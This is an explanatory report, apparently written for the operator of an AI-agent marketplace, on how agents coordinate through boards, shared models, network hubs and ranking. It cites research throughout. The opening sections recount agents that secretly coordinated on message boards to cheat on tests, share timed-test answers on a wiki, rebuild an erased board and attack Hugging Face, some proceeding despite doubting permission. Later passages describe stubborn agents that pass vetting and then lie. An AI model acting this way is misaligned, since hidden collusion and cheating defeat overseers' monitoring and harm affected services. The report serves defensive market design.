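All 1,200 agents on the board could write to one another, but they did not use the board equally. One coordinator issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. A map of permissions would have missed this hub because every agent had the same permission to write. An operator therefore also needs a map of actual traffic, which it can draw only after the agents have started to communicate.

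OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how such boards usually began. One agent left a note or file as a memory aid for itself, and others noticed it and realised they could reply. Abrahamsson and colleagues saw the first half of this in their experiment. This suggests giving each agent a private place for notes, so that it has less reason to leave them where others can find them.

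Deleting the messages on a board does not remove the link between agents. OpenAI rebuilt the software store in early July for unrelated reasons, erasing a board that agents had used since May. By 8 July, agents had started a new one in the rebuilt store.

### How much the board itself changed

Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat on their task, so the 700 that became attackers were probably not well behaved to begin with. They may have been easy to persuade because the other agents' behaviour helped to justify what they were already doing.

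According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) before the incident. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so the board mainly attracted agents that were stuck. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that most agents that went looking had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The figure of over 90% is therefore a share of a self-selected group, not of the tens of thousands of agents in the test.

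Messages also appear to have changed what some agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted it had permission to act, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

The board's effect on what the agents could achieve is clearer than its effect on what they were willing to do. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Measuring the effect on willingness would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a board.

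Agents also used places other than the software store. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a little-used volunteer wiki, where they shared answers to a timed test. The investigators believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but much of it is unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki.

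This means an unplanned board may lie outside the market operator's system. If agents can post on public websites, they can communicate there, and the operator can't monitor every site or take any of them down.

### Common causes

Agents can also act together without a board. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one internal research model, so they may have joined in such numbers partly because copies of a model tend to reason alike. The participation figures can't show whether the board, the shared model or both were responsible.

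Anthropic has seen similar conformity in its own experiments. It started 30 agents at the same time, all running the same model, and asked them to build a game. Each had to name a branch (a working copy of the code), and 18 chose the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several separate runs gave their first story the same title, although Anthropic had not suggested a subject.

Some of this might happen with people too, since many would also pick an obvious name. To compare people with models, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming any city or any colour, and calculated how often two independent answers matched. For example, a model that names Tokyo 70% of the time and Paris 30% of the time would agree with a copy of itself 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

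| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Try to match the other | 31% | 72% |
| Try to differ from the other | 4% | 27% |

Pairs of different models still agreed 36% of the time when they had no reason to match. Mixing models therefore makes agents more varied, but not as varied as people. Giving the models different personal backgrounds also reduced agreement. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use than in its experiments because their instructions and histories will differ.

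Choosing a city has no consequences, but similar choices can do harm when agents compete for something scarce. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why agents that think alike overload a shared resource. Agents can safely follow the same rule if it has each of them decide at random, independently of the others. Suppose the market releases 60 cheap laptops at nine o'clock and 6,000 agents run on one model. If each agent had a 1% chance of trying to buy, about 60 would try, and nearly always between 35 and 85. But if all 6,000 draw the same conclusion from the same notice, they all try or none do.

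The job queue also connected the agents, so it was probably not purely a common cause. Each repeated request made it harder for other agents to get through, which gave them a reason to repeat their own. Anthropic suggests that a central forum might help by letting agents agree on a protocol, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The forum would also be a new board where agents could agree on prices as well as on taking turns.

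### Shared inputs and shared mistakes

Agents that share a model sometimes choose alike only when they also see the same information. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four copies of a model to decide separately whether to join an activity, with the aim that a third of them would. If each copy joined at random with a probability of one third, all four would make the same choice (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴ = 21% of the time.

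When each copy had its own random identification number, the groups came about as close to the target as they would have if the copies had chosen independently. When all four copies saw the same number, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected if agents had taken part at the same rate but chosen independently. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 88% and 22%. The agents behaved as if the number were a dice roll, and mostly took part when it fell in the lowest third of its range.

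Without any number, GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choices, so the shared number, not just the shared model, produced most of the agreement. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, as 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups with a shared number were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number to use worked far better.

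Order numbers, notices and price summaries all belong on the map for this reason. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a common website or codebase, could cause many agents to misbehave at once, which he distinguishes from bad behaviour that spreads from one agent to another. Timing is a clue to which has happened, and so to whether cutting links would help. Behaviour that spreads starts with a few agents and grows, while a common cause can affect thousands in the same minute.

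Common causes also make agents less useful as checks on each other. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always make the same errors, which makes the second check worthless. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured where real models fall between these extremes by asking three copies of a model to infer what a teammate in a game knew or wanted.

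| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

The newer model made far fewer errors, but when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about 80% of the time. An operator that asks three copies of a good model to check a suspicious listing may therefore get little more protection than one copy would give.

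Beaumaster and Schrater point out that shared errors can help on tasks that fail if any one agent is wrong. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time, such a task fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 20% of the time when their errors coincide. The operator should therefore look for shared models mainly where one agent is supposed to catch another's mistake.

### Mapping the market

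Suppose the market's 10,000 agents each exchange private messages with 12 others on average. That makes 60,000 links, or about 0.1% of the nearly 50 million possible pairs. If the market's operator mapped only these links, the market would look sparse, with most agents several steps apart.

Adding the places where agents can write and read gives a different picture. The last three rows are unplanned boards.

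| Channel or place | Who can write | Who can read | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Any agent | The recipient | Operator |
| Laptop sellers' corner | Its members | About 200 agents | Operator |
| Front page | Operator, and agents whose posts reach it | All 10,000 | Operator |
| Listings and past prices | Sellers | All 10,000 | Operator |
| Shop names | Sellers, at any time | All 10,000 | Operator |
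| Folder of repair notes | 3,000 agents | The same 3,000 | Operator |
| Delivery notes on a courier's website | Buyers and sellers | Anyone with the order number | The courier firm |

The operator created the folder so that repair shops could look up fault codes, but it lets about 4.5 million pairs of agents exchange any text. Sellers could use shop names to send short messages to the whole market if they can change the names at any time. The listings alone put every agent within one step of every seller.

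The next step is to map common causes, such as a shared model or a shared source of information. Suppose 6,000 agents run on one model, 2,500 on a second and 1,500 on a third. The chance that two randomly chosen agents share a model is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 44%. All the agents also receive the same daily price summary.

The five laptop sellers who stopped cutting prices have no links to one another on the map of private messages. When the operator adds the boards to the map, it shows that all five can read the same corner and watch one another's listings, and that three can edit the repair notes. The owners then disclose that four of the five agents run on the same model. Blocking private messages between rival sellers to prevent collusion would have changed nothing for these five.

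The operator can deal with the boards one at a time. Abrahamsson and colleagues advise separating shared stores, keeping each agent's entries under its own label and logging what agents write. The operator could give each repair shop a private folder, keep one common page of fault codes and limit shop names to one change a month. It does not control the courier's website, but it can ask the courier to restrict who sees the notes.

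The effect of shared models is harder to reduce. If the rates that Ballestero and colleagues measured for cities and colours applied to the market, two random agents would agree about 46% of the time (0.44 × 58% + 0.56 × 36%). Spreading the agents evenly over five models would lower this only to about 40%. For scarce goods such as the 60 cheap laptops, the operator would do better to draw lots in its own software than to hope the agents choose differently.

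Owners may not know or disclose which model their agents use, so the operator may have to estimate how similar the agents are. The operator could ask a few hundred of them the same open-ended question and count how often their answers match. It also has to update the map whenever it adds a feature, since even a box for gift messages would give agents another place to write.

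## Choosing how many links agents have and limiting hubs

Once the market's operator has mapped the links, it can decide how many each agent may have. That number affects how quickly agents settle on shared conventions and how many agents it takes to replace a convention. A committed minority is a group of agents that always push the same convention, and the critical mass is the smallest such group that overturns an established convention. A committed minority need not be malicious. For example, a trading firm might set its 300 agents to write "tested" on any laptop that switches on, because the firm has always used the word that way.

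### How a convention forms

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which agents try to choose the same word as a partner. Sellers on the market could call the same laptop "renewed" or "restored", for example, and either word would do as long as everyone used it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models. One encounter has five steps:

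1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the rules, the allowed words and a record of its last five encounters, with both agents' words and its own points.
3. Both agents choose a word at the same time, without knowing who the other is.
4. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the encounter to its record and drops the oldest one.

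The instructions do not mention a wider population, so agents have a reason to match their partners but none to seek general agreement. Even so, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each.

The agreement comes from agents repeating words that matched. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 used the same word again 99.4% of the time after a first encounter that matched, and switched words 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A word that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, so more agents repeat it.

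Groups can also favour one word when individual agents do not. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M at first picked each about half the time. But after two mismatches, agents that had picked M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had picked Q and then M returned to Q 45% of the time. Groups therefore tended to settle on M, which could not have been predicted from agents' first choices.

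*The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) describes an older version of the game, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says one word from its list. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list. An agent that knows only "renewed" must therefore hear "restored" at least twice before it drops the old word. Because a convention needs repeated exposure, unlike a rumour, which an agent can pass on after one hearing, it matters whom an agent keeps meeting.

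Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may simply recognise the game from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer could predict the outcome for the whole population. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that groups favoured particular words even when individual agents had no initial preference. Textbook knowledge of coordination games would not explain why groups settle on M rather than Q.

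The objection matters less to an operator than to a social scientist, because agents on a real market have the same training data. It is still a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers, since agents may coordinate less neatly without a list of words and a table of points.

### How a small group overturns one

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured a critical mass in people. They put 194 people into ten online groups and paid pairs to give the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

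In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most of the other participants were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. In their mathematical model, for instance, the critical mass rises when people remember more past encounters.

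Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They filled every agent's record with one word and then added committed agents, which always used the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which word the group started with. One group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned its word without any committed agents.

For the market's 10,000 agents, that range is 200 to 6,700. An operator would need a much narrower estimate to plan with. These experiments also didn't model a network that limits which agents can meet, so any agent could meet any other.

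### Four networks of up to 100,000 agents

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran the naming game on four kinds of network, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Because running a live model for every encounter would have cost too much, they used policies, which are tables of how likely a model is to choose each word after every possible record of five encounters.

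The policies came from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). Flint, Aiello and colleagues had checked that the policies reproduce the behaviour of live models. They cover four models that are now fairly old: Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Every agent in a population used the same model and chose between the two words in one of eleven pairs, such as "tall" and "short".

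| Network | Links per agent, with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 9,999 |
| With hubs | 4 to 100, average 8.6 |
| Nearly equal | At least 4, average 4.8 |
| Equal | Exactly 4 |

For three of the models, agents agreed fastest in the well-mixed population, then in the network with hubs, then in the nearly equal network, and slowest in the equal one. Every round had the same number of encounters, so the denser networks were not faster because agents met more often.

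A modest number of links per agent removed most of the delay in reaching agreement. With 4 links each, QwQ-32B agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as in a well-mixed population, depending on the words. With 16 links each they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. Llama 3.1 was the exception, agreeing faster on sparse networks for some words.

The network changed which word won in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, both with GPT-4o. Its well-mixed populations chose "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs, while its equal networks chose "short" in at least 94.5%.

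### What reshuffling the neighbours isolates

Agents in a network have fewer links than agents in a well-mixed population, and they keep meeting the same neighbours. To separate these effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control that kept each agent's number of links but redrew all the connections before each encounter. Any result that disappears in this control must depend on agents keeping the same neighbours.

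On the network with hubs, the hubs began matching their partners reliably somewhat earlier than agents with few links did. Reshuffling left this lead almost unchanged at the point where 80% of encounters had matched, so the hubs were ahead simply because they had more encounters.

Reshuffling sped up general agreement by 14% in the median case and by 45% for the ten slowest combinations. Agents with fixed neighbours can settle on a local word that differs from the rest of the population's, and these local words take time to disappear.

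But in one case, agents needed lasting neighbours to reach agreement. Large well-mixed populations of Llama 3.1 agents never settled on either "young" or "old". On the equal and nearly equal networks they settled on one in every run, but they never did when their neighbours were reshuffled.

### Hubs are the cheapest place to attack

Passaro and colleagues then started populations of 10,000 agents with full agreement on one word and added a committed minority pushing the other. They placed the minority in the best-connected positions, in random positions or in the positions with the fewest links. The table shows medians for the network with hubs. The market also has 10,000 agents, so the percentages convert directly into numbers of agents there.

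| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass | Agents on the market | Link ends they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 260 | About 14,000 |
| Random | 16.0% | 1,600 | About 14,000 |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 3,490 | About 14,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures on links. Each link has two ends, so 10,000 agents with 8.64 links on average have 86,400 link ends. The 260 best-connected agents have about 54 links each, and the 3,490 least-connected have about 4 each. Each of the three groups therefore holds about 16% of the link ends.

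If each encounter uses a randomly chosen link, as in the main simulations, a group with 16% of the link ends fills 16% of the places in encounters. The committed group's share of conversations seems to matter, not its share of the population. The nearly equal network fits this too. Its critical mass was 12.8% when the committed agents were chosen at random and 15.4% when they were the agents with the fewest links, and both groups hold about 13% of the link ends.

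Results varied widely around these medians. The mean critical mass for hubs was 9%, or 900 agents, because some words were far harder to overturn than others. In 27 of the conditions tested, the committed group had to include at least 95% of the population. In 15 others, all with Llama 3.1, the established word collapsed even with no committed agents. However, a hub attack never needed more agents than a random attack in the same condition.

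The committed agents did nothing unusual except refuse to change. They sent no hidden instructions and broke no rules, so a filter for malicious messages would not detect them.

### Sparse networks are often easier to overturn

Passaro and colleagues found that, when committed agents were placed at random, sparse networks were easier to change in most cases, even though a committed agent with four links can directly influence only four others. The table gives the median critical mass for each model. The favoured word is the one that a well-mixed population tends to choose when it starts with no established word.

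| Model and word to overturn | Equal, 4 links | Nearly equal | With hubs | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, favoured | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, favoured | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B, favoured | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
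| Llama 3.1, favoured | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1, other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight rows, fewer links meant a smaller critical mass. If the market's agents all ran on Phi-4, 1,280 committed agents could overturn a favoured word when everyone had four links, compared with 2,880 in a well-mixed market. With Llama 3.1, it took more committed agents with four links (3,070) than in a well-mixed market (2,370). The other two rows show no clear trend.

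Passaro and colleagues did not report the reshuffling control for committed minorities, but the result for the equal network follows from their mathematics, because constantly reshuffling that network makes it equivalent to a well-mixed population. The gap between 12.8% and 28.8% for Phi-4 must therefore come from agents repeatedly meeting the same four neighbours.

A plausible reason is that committed agents cluster by chance. If 13% of agents are committed and sit at random positions, about 8% of the others have at least two of them among their four neighbours. Those agents hear the new word in at least half of their encounters, while every agent in a well-mixed population hears it only 13% of the time. Once they switch, they put pressure on their own neighbours. Keeping the same neighbours can also protect a convention, because an agent surrounded by loyal users keeps hearing the old word.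 This second effect may be stronger for Llama 3.1, but nobody has tested why that model differs.

### Why a small trial can mislead

The critical mass an operator measures on a few dozen agents before opening the market may not hold for the larger population. Flint and colleagues found that early luck can decide which word wins in small groups, but luck matters less as groups grow, until every run ends with the same word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest of four populations and every run in the largest.

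The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size can also reverse the result. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related pattern for three models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less. A trial with 50 agents may therefore understate how readily 10,000 agents will follow one another.

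### Overturning a convention in two steps

The critical mass also depends on which new convention the committed agents push. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured it for every pair in a set of eight words, using four small open models and assuming a large, well-mixed population. With one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move the population from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. On the market, that would be 300 agents in one direction and over 6,300 in the other.

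This asymmetry lets a group reach a difficult target through an intermediate word. Suppose 10,000 sellers agree that "tested" means a two-hour diagnostic, and changing this directly to "switches on" would take 40% of them, or 4,000 agents. If changing it to a thirty-minute test takes 12%, and going from there to "switches on" takes 15%, then 1,500 agents could make the change in two steps. These percentages are invented, but Flint and colleagues found real routes of this kind, including some to words that no committed group could establish directly.

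Such routes are uncommon. When a different group carries out each of the two steps, so that the group sizes add up, fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word beat the direct route. A few words were the intermediates in many of the good routes, so a defender could watch those words in particular.

Sometimes the intermediate word lowered the critical mass just by being among the options, without any group promoting it. In another case, a group of 14% established its target word by promoting the intermediate word first and then switching, while promoting the target directly would have taken 17%. If the group switched too late, the population stayed with the intermediate word. An operator that adds a new condition label to the listings could therefore unintentionally weaken an existing one.

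In all these naming games, every word was worth the same to every agent. In the market, sellers profit from a looser meaning of "tested" and buyers lose from it. The critical mass for a change that suits sellers could therefore be lower or higher than these experiments suggest, depending on how hard buyers resist.

### One agent that never changes its mind

The naming game suits choices between words, but agents also hold opinions with different degrees of confidence. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe these with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent forms its new belief from its original belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs:

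bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief in round t and sᵢ is its starting belief. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to its starting belief. A share αᵢ of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest goes to its neighbours' beliefs. Of the weight given to neighbours, wᵢⱼ is the share that goes to neighbour j, and these shares add up to 1.

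In the star of six agents, A is at the centre and B to F are around it. A is certain that a courier firm has gone bankrupt, so its belief is 1 and never changes. The other five start at 0, each with γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Their starting belief of 0 contributes nothing, and their current belief and A's belief each have a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

| Round | Calculation | Belief of B to F |
|---|---|---|
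| 1 | 0.45 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.45 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.74 |
| Eventually | 0.45 ÷ 0.55 | 0.82 |

The five agents end up 82% confident in a claim for which A gave no evidence. They stay below 100% only because they keep some attachment to their starting belief. Without that attachment (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its belief would eventually convert every agent connected to it, directly or through others, in any network.

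Abedini and colleagues tested these ideas with six language models in groups of six. One agent received a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and instructions to defend it. They recorded how often agents that started with the right answer had given it up by the tenth round. The table compares their averages with the predictions of the Friedkin-Johnsen formula, calculated with the same γ and α as above and equal attention to all neighbours.

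| Position of the stubborn agent | Average belief of the other five, calculated | Agents misled, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.82 | 65% |
| Anywhere in an all-to-all network | 0.47 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.30 | 24% |

Only the order is comparable between the two columns, because they measure different things and the values of γ and α are illustrative. The formula also tracked the agents' stated beliefs round by round, explaining 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and task.

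The stubborn agent's position matters even more in larger populations. With the same γ and α, one stubborn agent in an all-to-all network of 10,000 would raise the others' belief to only about 0.05%, because they each give it a tiny share of their attention. At the centre of a star, it would still raise their belief to 82%, regardless of the population's size. In the naming game, a hub's neighbours also heard from many other agents, which helps explain why overturning a word usually took hundreds of hubs rather than one.

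### What each choice costs

The most direct remedy is to cap how many links one agent may have. On the market, agents have 12 private links on average, or 120,000 link ends in total. If 16% of these were enough to overturn a convention, as in the network with hubs, a committed group would need 19,200. With a lower cap, it would take more agents to hold that many.

| Most links one agent may have | Smallest group that could hold 19,200 link ends |
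|---|---|
| 500 | 39 |
| 100 | 192 |
| 50 | 384 |
| 24 | 800 |

The 16% is a median from one simulated network, so the table is better for comparing caps than for predicting an attack. In the simulations, switching from the network with hubs to the one where agents had nearly equal numbers of links raised the critical mass at the best-connected positions from 260 agents to 640. It also lowered the critical mass at random positions from 1,600 to 1,280, but the second network had fewer links overall, which may explain part of the change.

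A cap on the number of links per agent slows agreement if it leaves agents with very few links, and it restricts large traders that have good reasons to deal with many customers. It does little if it covers only private messages, because the front page still connects agents to each other, like the centre of a star network. An owner can also get around the cap by registering more agents.

The operator could instead leave hubs in place and vet them. Only about 250 agents in a network like the one with hubs have 36 links or more, so checking them takes less work than checking everyone. But an attacker can easily pass a single check at the start. Abedini and colleagues scored agents on ten warm-up questions and told the others how far to trust each one. With GPT-5 mini, this reduced the share of misled agents from 19% to 2%. When the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied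 afterwards, the share rose to 83%, far higher than with no trust scores. Continuing to check a random fifth of the questions lowered it to 35%. The operator therefore has to keep vetting an agent for as long as it remains a hub, using questions whose answers the operator knows.

Rotating hubs limits how long any one agent stays central. In the star above, if a new centre that firmly disbelieves the bankruptcy replaced A after round 3, the other agents' belief would fall from 0.74 to 0.33, then 0.15, then 0.07. A convention may not recover this way. Flint and colleagues found that committed agents could often stop before the change was complete and the population would still adopt their word, so rotation has to come before the change can continue without them. Rotation also discards the experience of good hubs, and each change gives a bad agent another chance to become the hub. None of these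 studies tested rotation directly.

Adding links would make random attacks harder with Phi-4 and GPT-4o, but easier against some conventions with Llama 3.1. It would also speed up agreement on both good and bad conventions and expose more agents to each false claim. The operator could get part of the benefit without extra links by changing which agents deal with each other. In a network where all agents have the same number of links, constant reshuffling makes conventions as hard to overturn as in a well-mixed network, provided mixing helps with the model in use. But agents would lose their regular trading partners, and reshuffling does not protect hubs, because they keep their larger share of conversations.

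For the market, a cap on each agent's links is the safest first step, because hubs were the easiest target with every model. The operator could set the cap at 24, count posts and listings toward it as well as private messages, and vet the few traders that need an exemption. It should add links only after testing the models its agents use. These experiments gave every agent in a population the same model, so the operator should also test the mix of models in its market, and test again when many owners switch to a new one.

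## Choosing what gets passed on and ranked up

A cap on links limits how many agents one agent can reach directly, but a post can travel much further if its readers pass it on or the software shows it to agents with no link to its author. The market's operator therefore has to decide whether agents can repost, what its software recommends, how pages order posts, and whether agents can see how popular something already is.

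### When one share leads to more than one

A cascade starts with a single decision. Suppose an agent has k contacts and one of them has just shared a post. The probability that the agent then shares it too is f(1,k), where the 1 stands for the one contact that has shared. If the agent does share the post, its k − 1 other contacts see it and face the same decision. When every agent has k contacts and few have seen the post yet, each new sharer leads on average to (k − 1) × f(1,k) more. A post can spread widely from a small start when this number exceeds 1:

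(k − 1) × f(1,k) > 1

This is the simplest form of a condition the sociologist Duncan Watts published in 2002. It works like the earlier sum for the false claim about a courier, except that the chance of sharing now depends on how many contacts an agent has.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured that chance for four political posts. Among agents with three contacts, one of which had shared, 82% shared a post on gun rights and 23% shared a post on defunding the police. If every agent had three contacts, the condition would give:

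- Gun rights: 2 × 0.82 = 1.64, so the post spreads.
- Defunding the police: 2 × 0.23 = 0.46, so the post dies out.

The agent that starts a post can show it to three contacts instead of two, because none of them passed it the post. The gun post therefore gains about 2.5 sharers in the first round, 4 in the second and 210 in the tenth, if the network is large enough. The police post gains 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 sharers in the first three rounds and ends with about 2.3 in total, including the agent that started it.

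### What 1,000 agents did with four posts

Baumann and Starnini ran 1,000 agents on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They told each agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They then showed it a one-sentence post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare it. If an agent declined, they asked it again whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

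Neither the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared a post nor the number alone determined whether the agent shared it. Many older theories assume that people respond to one or the other. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The next table shows when an agent became more likely than not to share. The last column follows from the other two.

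| Contacts an agent has | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Agents with more contacts gave in only after a larger number of those contacts had done so, though that number was a smaller fraction of their total. The same would apply to a hub on the market.

The wording of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts.

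| Post | Shared by agents with 2 contacts, 1 of which had shared | Shared by agents with 3 contacts, 1 of which had shared |
|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% |

Baumann and Starnini tested the posts on three networks. Two had random links, with agents averaging 2 contacts in one and 5 in the other. The third had hubs, and its agents averaged about 6 contacts.

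Agents in a real network have different numbers of contacts, so Watts's condition has to average over them. On the network where agents have 2 contacts on average, the result is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. The gun post's value is below 1.64 partly because some links lead to agents with no other contacts. About 27% of links lead to an agent with two contacts and another 27% to an agent with three. These agents account for 0.71 of the 0.79 (0.27 × 1 × 1.00 + 0.27 × 2 × 0.82), which means agents with more contacts rarely shared the post after seeing one contact share it.

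Although 0.79 is below 1, about 30 starting sharers among the 1,000 agents were enough for the gun post to reach half the network. The condition describes a post that starts with almost no sharers. With 30, some agents soon have two contacts that have shared, which gives them a second chance to share. Suppose an agent shares 23% of the time after the first contact and 50% of the time (an invented figure) after the second. The chance that it has shared after both is 1 − 0.77 × 0.50 = 62%. An operator should therefore not treat a figure just under 1 as safe, especially where one owner can start a post from many accounts.

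For a post to reach half the agents on the denser random network, between 5.9% and 20.6% of them had to share it at the start, depending on the post. On the network with hubs, the range was 5.6% to 14.7%. If these percentages held for the market's 10,000 agents, the easiest post to spread would need about 560 initial sharers and the hardest about 2,060.

Baumann and Starnini could predict most of these cascades from single agents' answers, but only when they tested each agent with the number of contacts it would have in the network. When they averaged the answers over all numbers of contacts, they predicted that posts on the network with hubs would take off from a starting share of almost zero, but the true share was at least 4%. Their predictions were mostly worse when they gave every agent the answers of one with 155 contacts. They then predicted that every post would spread when they matched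 the fraction of contacts, and that hardly any would when they matched the number.

The experiment used one small model, four posts and instructions that encouraged sharing, and the agents remembered nothing between decisions. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun post would change the result. The method should carry over to other agents better than the percentages do, but covering every number of contacts up to 155 took about two million questions per post.

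### How a ranking system changes the sum

Suppose the market's software recommends each newly shared post to three agents outside the sharer's contacts. The police post, which was dying out, now has five new readers per sharer instead of two:

(2 + 3) × 0.23 = 1.15

The post now spreads slowly, with the number of new sharers doubling about every five rounds, although neither the agents nor the post has changed. "Migration must be limited" would need four extra readers per sharer to pass 1, "Migration must be stopped" would need 49, and the gun post needs none. So a ranking system makes the most difference to posts that agents find moderately worth sharing.

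The calculation assumes that agents share a recommended post as often as one from a contact, which Baumann and Starnini did not test. If agents shared recommended posts less than 18% of the time instead of 23%, the total would fall below 1 and the post would die out. The total could also be higher than 1.15, because software that ranks by reactions gives a post more extra readers as it spreads.

### Visible counts and ranked lists among people

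Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how popularity counts affect people's choices. They set up an online music market where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were in one of eight separate copies of the market, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. The songs appeared in random positions in the first experiment and with the most downloaded first in the second.

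Counts made success more unequal in all eight copies, in both experiments. They also made it less predictable, because a song could do well in one copy and badly in another with the same songs and the same kinds of visitors. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity, but the layout also changed from a grid to a single column, which may explain part of the increase.

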